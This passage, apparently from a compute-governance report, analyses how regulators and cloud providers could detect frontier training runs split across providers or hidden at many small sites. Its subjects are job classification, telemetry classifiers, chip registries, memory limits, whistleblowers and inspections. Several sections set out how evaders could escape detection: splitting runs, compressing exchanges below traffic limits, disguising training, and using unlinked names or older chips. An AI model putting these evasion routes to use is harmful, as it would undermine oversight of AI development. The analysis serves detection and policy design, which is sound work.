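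Seferis and Fist accept that the fourth assumption is only partly true so far, and they see the obstacle as political. Their goal, set out in the fifth assumption, is to stretch a hidden run to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date, rather than to make it impossible.

Each provider first classifies its jobs. If the customer says a job is training, the provider classifies it as training. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's total compute, its rate of compute and the bandwidth between its servers with fixed limits. A job over all three limits counts as training, a job over one or two as potentially training, and a job under all three as something else. The suggested limit on total compute is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. It is this low because many smaller jobs may add up to a large one.

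Seferis and Fist respond to the problem of masking by arguing that a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the compute, speed and bandwidth that training needs. The argument is convincing for compute. It is weaker for bandwidth, because low-communication methods reduce how much training needs, but a job has to exceed only one limit to count as potential training.

The second stage looks for jobs that belong together:

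1. Take one customer's jobs from all providers and keep those that might be training.
2. In every period, add up the compute of jobs that ran one after another.
3. Add up the compute of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. Do the same for combinations of the two.
5. Mark the customer for inspection if any total exceeds the legal threshold or any average rate exceeds the rate limit.

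Seferis and Fist would set the rate limit so low that nobody below it could train a frontier model in under three or four years. For a 10^26 FLOP model, the limit would be roughly 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 2,500 H100s at 40% utilisation. Any group of jobs that reached 10^26 FLOP in less than three years would have to exceed that rate, so the rate test would catch all but the slowest runs, and it can flag them months before their total compute reaches 10^26 FLOP.

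But the rate limit also flags many honest customers. A company that serves a popular chatbot from 3,000 H100s would go on the list for inspection. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the rate limit would be ten times lower, at about 250 chips.

The second step adds up jobs in sequence without checking whether one continued from another's weights, so unrelated models trained in a row would look like a single run until an inspector checked. The procedure also goes through every possible subset of jobs, about a trillion for a customer with 40 jobs. A real system would need a shortcut, such as adding up all linked jobs in each period.

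### The method on an invented set of jobs

Seferis and Fist argue for the procedure but don't run it on real jobs. In an invented example of how it works, one company rents from three providers, called North, East and West, and says that none of its jobs is training.

| Job | Provider | Days | Compute (FLOP) | Average rate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 1–90 | 6 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^17 |
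| 2 | East | 1–90 | 6 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^17 |
| 3 | West | 91–180 | 7 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^17 |
| 4 | West | 1–90 | 4 × 10^22 | 5.1 × 10^15 |

The legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the rate limit is 10^18 FLOP/s. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on data exchange a few orders of magnitude below the size of a frontier model times the expected number of updates. A model with 500 billion weights takes up a terabyte at two bytes per weight, so 100,000 updates come to 100,000 terabytes. Dividing this by 1,000 gives a limit of 100 terabytes.

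Job 4 is under every limit, so it can be excluded. The other three each use more than 10^24 FLOP, so they count as potentially training, but none of them exceeds the rate limit alone. Jobs 1 and 3 in sequence add up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP over 180 days, or 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is still below the rate limit.

Suppose jobs 1 and 2 are two replicas of one model, synchronising every 100 steps with 4-bit updates, as in Google's 2025 experiment. This cuts the traffic about 400-fold, to 250 terabytes. That still exceeds the exchange limit, so the procedure adds the two jobs together, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The company goes onto the list for inspection, although all its jobs combined are less than a fifth of the legal threshold.

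If the company had instead rented under three names that nobody had linked, the procedure would have run once for each name, found nothing unusual, and marked none of them for inspection. It takes a customer's identity as an input and cannot work it out.

The procedure could also miss the connection when the names are linked, if the training method changed. With the compression used for Covenant-72B and an exchange every 30 steps, each replica would send the other about 46 terabytes over the whole run. That is below the limit, so the procedure would treat jobs 1 and 2 as unrelated. A limit of 10 terabytes would identify them as one run. If the replicas could exchange as rarely as every 500 steps with the same compression, they would send under 3 terabytes and stay below that limit too, though nobody has shown that this works for a large model.

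### How well the assumptions have held up

Seferis and Fist assessed low-communication training using experiments with models of up to a billion weights, trained on four servers of eight chips each. They noted that these experiments were about three orders of magnitude short of the frontier and doubted that the methods would scale. The later Covenant-72B is still well short of the frontier, but it weakens their doubt.

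Seferis and Fist also argued that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave an exchange large enough to notice. For a frontier model, this is true of the total volume. But the example shows that a large total helps only if the limit is low enough, and a regulator would have to revise the limit whenever somebody published a better method for reducing traffic. Seferis and Fist do recommend regular reviews.

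Another of their signs has become less reliable. They wrote that a training run normally exchanges no data with the outside world, so a provider could treat any training job that did as suspicious. Several legitimate training runs have since done so openly, as the section on training methods described.

They acknowledge that the procedure clearly fails for training that needs almost no data exchange. If a developer trains eight experts separately and merges them afterwards, the procedure can add the starting model's compute to that of each expert separately, but it never adds up the compute of all eight.

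The assumption that there are fewer than ten providers was already doubtful. Lennart Heim and colleagues listed nine leading operators of very large data centres in 2024, including Apple and Meta, which mainly use their own machines. By 2025, Heim and Konstantin Pilz estimated that about a dozen companies had data centres capable of supplying a frontier run. There doesn't seem to be a published count for 2026.

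Seferis and Fist say that the exact number of companies isn't important, and they are right that a central body could take reports from twenty as easily as from nine. But they count companies able to host a whole frontier run, and hosting one piece of a run takes far fewer chips. Each of the first two jobs in the example would fit on about 2,000 H100s, which many more companies can supply. A reporting duty that covered only the dozen largest providers could miss most of the places where a piece might be.

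### Why a provider sees more than a network operator

Seferis and Fist are optimistic that exchanges between replicas will be visible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about monitoring internet traffic. Almost all of this traffic is now encrypted, so a network operator can see how much data passes and where it goes, but not what it contains. In Robi Rahman's simulations, a run of more than 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 Mbit/s at each small site, while the average American household can upload at 57 Mbit/s. Rahman thinks these conditions favour the evader, although more research might find a usable monitoring method.

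The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different observers. In the example, 46 terabytes over 90 days averages about 47 Mbit/s. To a network operator, that looks like the traffic of one busy household among millions. The cloud provider can see that this traffic comes from nearly 2,000 chips running at full load for three months, and it knows who is paying for them.

Even the provider couldn't identify the training run from traffic volume alone. By the figures used earlier for text inference, the same chips answering questions with a 100-billion-weight model would exchange about 320 Mbit/s, nearly seven times as much as in training. But a chatbot sends its answers to a great many addresses, while a training replica sends its updates to a few other replicas or a central server.

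A provider could look for that pattern alone, but it can't tell who is at the other end. Kryś and colleagues think the volume of data and the IP addresses might reveal parallel jobs, but expect this to be hard unless providers share information. North would have to ask East which customer was using a certain address on a certain day. Cloud companies compete, and Heim and colleagues note that sharing client details is commercially sensitive and may raise antitrust problems. It seems better to send the records to a regulator, which could match them without passing them on.

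Rahman's sites have no cloud provider, because the developer owns the chips and hides them. Only the network operator could then detect the run, so the pessimism about detection is justified.

### Recognising training from power and temperature

If the rate limit flags many honest customers, providers need a way to tell training from other work. Researchers at MIT published data on more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Classifiers trained on that data could tell ten kinds of model apart with 95% accuracy, according to Heim and colleagues, but nobody running those jobs was trying to hide anything.

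Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected when someone disguises it. Every second, they took nine readings from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory in use. Taking these readings doesn't slow the chip or reveal anything about the customer's data or model. Their 1,404 runs, on nine models of chip, included ordinary training, inference, scientific computing, video work, cryptocurrency mining and 421 runs of disguised training.

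In each of the study's five rounds, the researchers devised new disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on the results. To see how it would handle unfamiliar disguises, they left one family of disguises at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on the omitted family.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All runs together | 98.2% classified correctly |
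| Training recognised as training | 98.9% |
| Other work mistaken for training | 3.06% |
| Unfamiliar disguises, several chips | At least 99.6% detected |
| Unfamiliar disguises, designed with inside knowledge of the classifier | 43–87% detected |

The last row shows the worst case, in which the evader has studied the classifier. Before retraining, these evaders escaped detection up to 94% of the time. A provider should therefore keep its classifier secret and update it often.

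Rahman and Tajdari think physics gives defenders a lasting advantage. The backward pass makes training on a word take about three times as much energy as reading it. This constrains the evader, but an observer who can't count the words can't directly measure the energy used per word. The classifier therefore also has to rely on patterns over time, which the evader can change more easily.

These results are impressive for such simple readings, but they come from machines with at most eight chips, and a piece of a frontier run would use thousands. The readings must also be genuine. A cloud customer using a virtual machine can't alter them, but the hardware's owner can, and a customer renting a bare server perhaps can too. For those cases, Rahman and Tajdari call for tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protected monitoring software, but no chip yet offers regulators this combination.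 *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a related attempt to recognise language-model training from a chip's power use, tested on a single chip.

Seferis and Fist's method treats every sufficiently large job as potential training, whatever its power readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore seem to overstate the problem when they say the method fails if customers can disguise their work. A classifier would mainly help a provider narrow down the list of possible training runs. But if the provider trusts the classifier enough to remove jobs from that list, a customer could avoid detection by disguising a training run.

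### How many alarms would be false

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose providers run 100,000 jobs in a year, of which 10 belong to hidden training runs. A test detects 95% of the hidden ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- True alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, there would be about 10 true alarms and 3,060 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

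The classifier recognises training, and most training is legal. If 20,000 of the 100,000 jobs were legal training, even a flawless classifier would flag 20,010 jobs. Picking out the ten illegal ones would require linking jobs to one another.

Their error rates also apply to 30-second stretches of readings, not whole jobs. A month-long job contains 86,400 such stretches, so raising an alarm after a single suspicious one would flag almost every long job. Requiring most stretches to look like training would cause far fewer false alarms, but might miss a job that trained only part of the time.

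Testing only big jobs greatly reduces the number of false alarms. If just 2,000 of the jobs are over 10^24 FLOP and all ten hidden ones are among them, the original test gives about 20 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones. But splitting up a run makes each piece smaller, so a provider can't raise the cutoff very far. Adding a second test with the same error rates would cut the original 1,000 false alarms to 10 while keeping 9 true ones, provided its errors were independent of the first test's. They probably wouldn't be if both tests relied on power readings.

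Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be involved and think missing a dangerous run would be much worse. Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Both positions make sense if the provider first asks the customer what the job is, compares the answer with the readings, and calls in the regulator only if the two don't match. A thousand such questions a year, spread over a dozen or more companies, is not a great burden.

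### The law on cloud customers in December 2026

US law on renting chips remotely has developed mainly to keep China from getting them rather than to measure training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, took the position in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip abroad even if export controls barred anyone from shipping that chip to it.

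In early 2024 the department proposed that US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, had called for the reports. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS told cloud companies to treat it as a red flag if they were helping to train certain advanced models for companies based in restricted countries. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

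The current rules come from 2026:

- **January:** A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some AI chips to go to China on several conditions. One is that the buyer runs rigorous KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
- **June:** Two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily.
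- **November:** The department issued an interim rule on remote access. BIS (2026) gives its purpose as preventing companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

The law firm Wiley explains the November rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in one of a list of restricted countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places. The rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, and some companies have another 90 days to comply with parts of it.

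The cutoff is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' rated speed. This is about 760 high-end chips, using the conversion in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That many H100s could do around 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. If the cutoff applies to each data centre separately, as Wiley's wording suggests, a company would need about 43 data centres to reach 10^26 FLOP in three months while keeping each one below the cutoff.

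The reference to ultimate parents is useful well beyond export control because it pushes data centres to find out who really owns their customers, which is the information Seferis and Fist's method needs most. But the rule covers only customers linked to certain countries. None of these measures requires a provider to check an American customer, count the compute in a training run, or find out what the customer rents elsewhere. The Cloud Security Act would make reporting voluntary, which suggests that its sponsors don't think providers have a general duty to report now. Kryś and colleagues complained in 2025 that work on KYC and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with split runs, and their complaint still seems fair for domestic customers.

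### Does a published threshold tell people how to avoid it?

The policy writer Dean Ball makes a more basic objection in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. KYC checks on every cloud customer would be a massive burden, so drafters apply them only above a compute threshold. California's vetoed bill SB 1047, for example, would have covered customers renting enough compute to train a model that the bill regulated. Ball argues that such a threshold shows anyone who wants to stay anonymous exactly how to do so, by splitting the run and staying below the limit at each facility.

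Ball acknowledged what nobody knew at the time, including whether a run could span data centres with different owners or use different kinds of chip. The Covenant-72B run has since spanned data centres with different owners, and Google has used different kinds of chip in one run, both at much smaller scale than a frontier run. So the objection is stronger now than when Ball made it.

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a developer would struggle to stay below a compute threshold by splitting a training run across providers. Each new generation of models took about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were slightly above current models, the developer would need more than ten providers to train the next one. It would be difficult to find that many with enough spare chips, and even harder to do so unnoticed. This is less reassuring in 2026, when Anthropic has trained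 most of its new models with under 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold were 10^26, a developer who wanted to use 1.5 × 10^26 would need only two providers.

Kryś and colleagues instead reply that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but not how many they need. Splitting a run doesn't make it cheaper, so still only a few organisations could afford a frontier run. A regulator can therefore start with a short list of suspects, even if it can't see the jobs they run.

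A regulator can also make the published legal threshold harder to evade by having providers record much smaller jobs. Under Seferis and Fist's proposal, providers would record jobs starting at a hundredth of the threshold, so a developer would have to split a run of 10^26 FLOP into more than a hundred pieces to avoid being recorded for total compute. Some pieces might still be recorded for exceeding the rate or bandwidth limits. Lawmakers could also ban deliberate splitting, but prosecutors would then have to prove intent.

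Ball's objection holds for a threshold that applies to each facility separately. It is much weaker against a threshold on everything a customer rents, wherever it is, because splitting the run doesn't change the total. To enforce that kind of threshold, a regulator would need providers to pool their records and know who owns their customers. The November rule begins to address ownership, but only for customers from a few countries, and no American law yet requires providers to pool their records.

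## Chip registries, memory thresholds, inspections and whistleblowers

Cloud records, receipts and limits on links all need the cooperation of a cloud provider, a chipmaker or the owner of a data centre that inspectors already know about. A developer who buys chips and hides them at many small sites may avoid all three parties. But the developer still has to buy the chips from someone, house them and employ people to maintain them, which leaves evidence whatever the training method.

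### A register of who holds the chips

A chip registry is a list of AI chips and their holders. Owners must report each chip when they acquire it, pass it on or scrap it. Fist and Grunewald proposed one in 2023 to stop smuggling, and MIRI's draft international agreement includes a similar proposal.

The registry lists chips by owner, so if one company holds chips at 34 small sites, the list shows this before any training begins. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* considers a registry especially effective against dispersed runs, because they waste compute and therefore need more chips. The simulated run that reaches the EU's threshold performs about 2.7 times as many operations as a centralised run would need, so its organiser has more chips to account for.

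Like cloud records, a registry gives only an upper limit on the size of any run, and an owner can hide how many chips it has by registering them under companies that nobody has linked. A registry also misses smuggled chips unless someone notices they are gone.

Regular check-ins would help with that. If chips had to report their location and a large number stopped, Rahman argues, the authorities would know something was wrong. However, chips also go silent because they break. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, about 4,800 chips in a registry of ten million would fail each day, so a regulator would learn little from the worldwide number of silent chips. An owner of 5,000 chips should have only two or three failures a day, so 3,000 silent chips would stand out. The regulator should therefore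 look for silences that share an owner, a seller or a date.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A trusted server can check where a chip is by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Using several servers in different places narrows down the location.

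Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is good enough for export control, which mostly depends on knowing which country a chip is in. But if a training run were spread across several sites in the same city, they would look like one site. The check also can't show who is using a chip, and a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake the result.

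On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software estimates a chip's location from server readings and signal delay, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia also visits customers after delivery to check that the products are still there.

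Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the smallest site in Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run would have. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or how many of its chips are in use, so nobody can work out what share the software covers. Nvidia supports the signed reports only on its two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The requirement also doesn't apply to American cloud companies or anyone who keeps their chips for their own use.

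### Chips made before the controls

Older chips are the biggest gap in any scheme that relies on chips' own reports, because many of them cannot be updated to support location checks or licences.

This matters more because a training run can combine old and new chips. Google has trained one model on two generations of its chips without losing quality. If a company performs 7 × 10^24 FLOP on licensed chips and another 4 × 10^24 on older, unlicensed ones, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the EU's threshold, but the licence records show only the 7 × 10^24, which is under it.

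A paper registry can still include old chips, because owners can declare chips that have no built-in way to report their use. Manufacturers and dealers also have records of the original buyers. Those records become less reliable with each resale, and a registry that starts today has to rely on honest declarations for chips that have already been resold. So a regulator should treat the total from licensed chips as a minimum whenever the same owner may hold older ones.

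### What Congress had agreed by December 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of chip tracking compulsory for exports. As of 4 December 2026, it was close to passing but not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. He had not publicly backed the bills before, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

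The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, an association member, privately said the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

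The bill may do less than its name suggests. It lets the Commerce Department choose between site inspections, statements from companies and location checks by signal delay. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, went through the version that a House committee passed in March and found several weaknesses. Rehman isn't a lawyer, but quotes the text, and the objections hold up:

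- The Commerce Department would have a year to require any security mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill.
- Stronger mechanisms could take four years, with two for a study and two more for the requirement. If the bill passes this month, that means December 2030.
- Inspections would be "periodic", so an owner might know when to expect one.
- The department may keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but doesn't have to.

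Of these, the optional record is the most important for finding dispersed runs, because it would amount to a registry. The March text is also limited to chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them, so it would not cover a developer who spread a run over small sites inside the United States.

### A limit on memory as well as speed

MIRI's draft agreement would make owners register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. Rahman proposes adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount 16 H100s hold, and requiring registration if a cluster exceeds either limit. The memory limit counts only the fast memory attached to AI chips.

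Some chips have much more memory for their speed than others, so a site can stay within the speed limit and still have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. Memory determines how large a model the site can train alone. With less memory, the organiser has to train a smaller model or split a larger one between sites, and both waste compute.

Rahman estimates that the memory limit would cut the largest model that one unregistered site can hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. The organiser would need about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality. The cost of a 10^25 FLOP run would rise from $31 million to roughly $46 million.

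These estimates probably measure different things, since five times as many sites should cost far more than 50% extra. The 50% is the extra cost of reaching 10^25 operations, and the resulting model may be worse. In Rahman's simulations each site costs between about $700,000 and $900,000, so matching the original quality with five times as many sites would make the hardware more than four times as expensive. That expense would deter somebody who wants a good model much more than somebody who only wants to pass the threshold.

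The limit also would not affect Rahman's cheapest run, at $1.6 million, or the two most expensive, at $2.3 billion and $3.8 billion, because their sites already fit within 1,280 gigabytes. It would affect only the four runs that cost between $6 million and $441 million.

Rahman says the burden on everybody else would be minimal, because ordinary AI servers hold 640 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s does hold that much, but the figure is out of date for new servers. Rahman's own figures for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack come to 192 gigabytes and 2.25 petaFLOP/s per chip (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second). The table applies these per-chip figures to smaller groups of the same chips.

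| Chips | Memory (limit 1,280 GB) | 16-bit speed (limit 15.84 petaFLOP/s) | Must register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | 7.9 | No |
| 6 GB200-type chips | 1,152 GB | 13.5 | No |
| 7 GB200-type chips | 1,344 GB | 15.75 | Yes, for memory |
| 8 GB200-type chips | 1,536 GB | 18.0 | Yes, for both |

So a single eight-chip server of the current generation would need to be registered. Every participant in Covenant-72B would probably have had to register, since the organisers expected each to bring at least eight current-generation B200s. A university department that bought one such server would have to register too.

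Most of this burden comes from MIRI's speed limit, which the eight-chip server exceeds anyway. The memory limit only lowers the number of chips an owner can keep unregistered from seven to six. Registering a server might only require filling in a form, but inspectors would have far more entries to check if the registry were full of single servers. Raising both limits would spare those owners from registering, but it would also let each hidden site do more computing.

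One passage in the proposal also gives the wrong memory threshold. It requires registration only for clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more, and describes these as usually having 17 or more chips. Seventeen H100s hold 1,360 gigabytes, so the intended figure is presumably 1,280. A threshold of 4,000 would exempt the eight-chip server on memory, but it would also lose most of the proposal's benefit.

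### Insiders

A small team in one secure building can run a central cluster, but a dispersed run needs people to buy, install and repair machines at many sites, and any of them might reveal it. Rahman therefore recommends paying people to report secret runs. An insider might also know who is in charge and where the other sites are, which a regulator would otherwise have to infer from network traffic or invoices.

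If each person who knows about a run independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them reports it rises with the number who know.

| Hidden run | People who know | Chance of at least one report in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre | 20 | 18% |
| 34 sites, two people each | 68 | 50% |
| 170 sites, two people each | 340 | 97% |

The simulated $31 million run has 34 sites, and the memory limit would raise that fivefold to 170. The limit may therefore do more good by forcing an organiser to involve more people than by raising the price of hardware.

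The 1% figure is invented, though, and the real decisions would not be independent. An organiser would try to hire loyal people, and a technician who looks after one rack may not know that it is part of something bigger. Public knowledge of what an illegal run looks like would help technicians recognise one, as would a simple way to ask a regulator about a suspicious site.

The model for a reward scheme is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The program has recovered billions of dollars. Paying a percentage works well when penalties are large, but California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million. The same formula would therefore pay at most $300,000, which may not be enough for someone who expects never to work in the industry again. A scheme for training runs would need larger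 penalties or fixed rewards.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up such rewards for people who report violations of chip export rules, and would let them report anonymously. Its sponsors introduced it in both chambers in 2025, and the Senate has passed it. Faisal does not list it among the three bills joining the defence bill, so it will probably need another route through Congress. The Act covers only exports, so somebody who reported an illegal training run on legally purchased chips would get no reward. Rahman suggests a parallel scheme to fix this.

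Whistleblower rewards work least well against governments. An engineer on a secret state project risks more than losing a job, and may have no safe way to contact a foreign regulator.

### Purchases and payments

Investigators can also trace payments. The hardware for Rahman's simulated runs costs from $1.6 million to $3.8 billion, and the organiser also has to pay for premises and staff. If 34 small firms in different towns all get their money from the same account or buy through the same broker, an auditor can link them without inspecting any chips. Rahman suggests auditing organisations suspected of hiding their chip purchases, much as investigators look for cash deposits split up to avoid reporting requirements.

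Rahman says purchases on this scale are easy to detect when private companies make them in a market economy. That is convincing for the runs that cost $441 million or more. It is less convincing at $31 million, because an honest new cloud company might spend that much on chips and each site costs less than $1 million. Payment records are therefore most useful once there is a suspect, and they are of little use against a state that can pay from a secret budget.

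### Inspections at short notice

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site with very little warning. Rahman's precedent is the arrangement the United States and Russia had from 2011 for inspecting each other's nuclear sites, with up to 18 visits a year. An inspector can count the chips, see what they hold in memory, and find out which other machines the site has been communicating with, so finding one site may expose the rest.

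The short notice is essential because an owner who knows the date can get rid of chips or records beforehand. If inspectors are only counting chips, an owner could instead bring missing ones back for the day. Rehman makes a similar complaint about the periodic audits in the Chip Security Act and wants random visits alongside the scheduled ones.

Inspections cannot be the main way to find sites. Eighteen visits a year would cover about half of the 34 sites in the $31 million run, and the $3.8 billion run has 4,706 sites. Inspectors need leads from a registry, an informant or a bank.

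Rahman recommends inspecting every site in a suspected network at the same time, because closing one may not stop the training run and would warn the others. In ordinary data-parallel training, closing one site would stop the run until the organiser changed the setup. Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's latest low-communication method, can continue when replicas disappear, and the remaining replicas still have copies of the model. If the run were split equally across 34 sites, closing one would remove only 3% of the computing power.

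Whoever finds the first site must either inspect it immediately or wait to trace the others. An immediate inspection secures the evidence there, but evidence at the other sites may disappear. Waiting allows the training to continue, perhaps for months. If the sites are in several countries, inspectors also need legal powers in all of them on the same day, which no existing agreement provides. Waiting probably makes sense only if the run is still far from the threshold.

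### How strong the measures are

Rahman rates six measures against two kinds of organiser, and recommends the last four.

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower schemes | High | Low | Very low |
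| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are one author's judgement. The simulations at least partly support the bandwidth and memory ratings, but nobody has tested a registry or a reward scheme against a hidden training run. The registry's high rating also assumes that it covers most chips, which won't be true for years. The low burden rating for the memory limit is hard to defend now that the limit covers single servers.

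Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, offer a broader comparison, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. They describe six layers of verification:

1. Security features built into the chips
2. Taps on the network between chips
3. Sensors for things like power use
4. Whistleblower schemes
5. Interviews with staff
6. Work by national intelligence agencies

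They think that a full version of any one layer could verify an agreement alone, and that several together would compensate for one another's failures. The three technical layers still need a lot of research before they are hard to get around. The three that rely on people could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on the number of accomplices and how loyal and good at lying those accomplices are. Interviews are not on Rahman's list, but they would work well against a dispersed run because staff at 34 sites would all have to tell the same story.

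Baker and colleagues seem less confident in whistleblowers than Rahman, but they are mainly concerned with states determined to cheat, and Rahman also rates whistleblowers low for that case. They and Rahman disagree more about inspections. Rahman recommends inspections as a measure in their own right, while Baker and colleagues put inspections for undeclared clusters among the less robust extras, along with financial audits and satellite images. Their caution seems right for small sites, since inspectors first have to find the building, and a room with two servers would be hard to pick out by satellite.

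Rahman also doubts that any single measure would defeat a determined state. For dispersed runs, this is more plausible than the more optimistic view that each layer could be enough alone. Network taps and power sensors work only where somebody has installed them. To find hidden chips, the technical layers depend on chain-of-custody records for each chip, or on chips and servers that do not work outside the rules. Older hardware is again a problem for both.

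The two studies also cover runs of different sizes. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that smaller projects can keep their privacy. Rahman's $31 million run takes two years on several hundred chips. It would exceed the EU's threshold but be too small for the six layers to cover.
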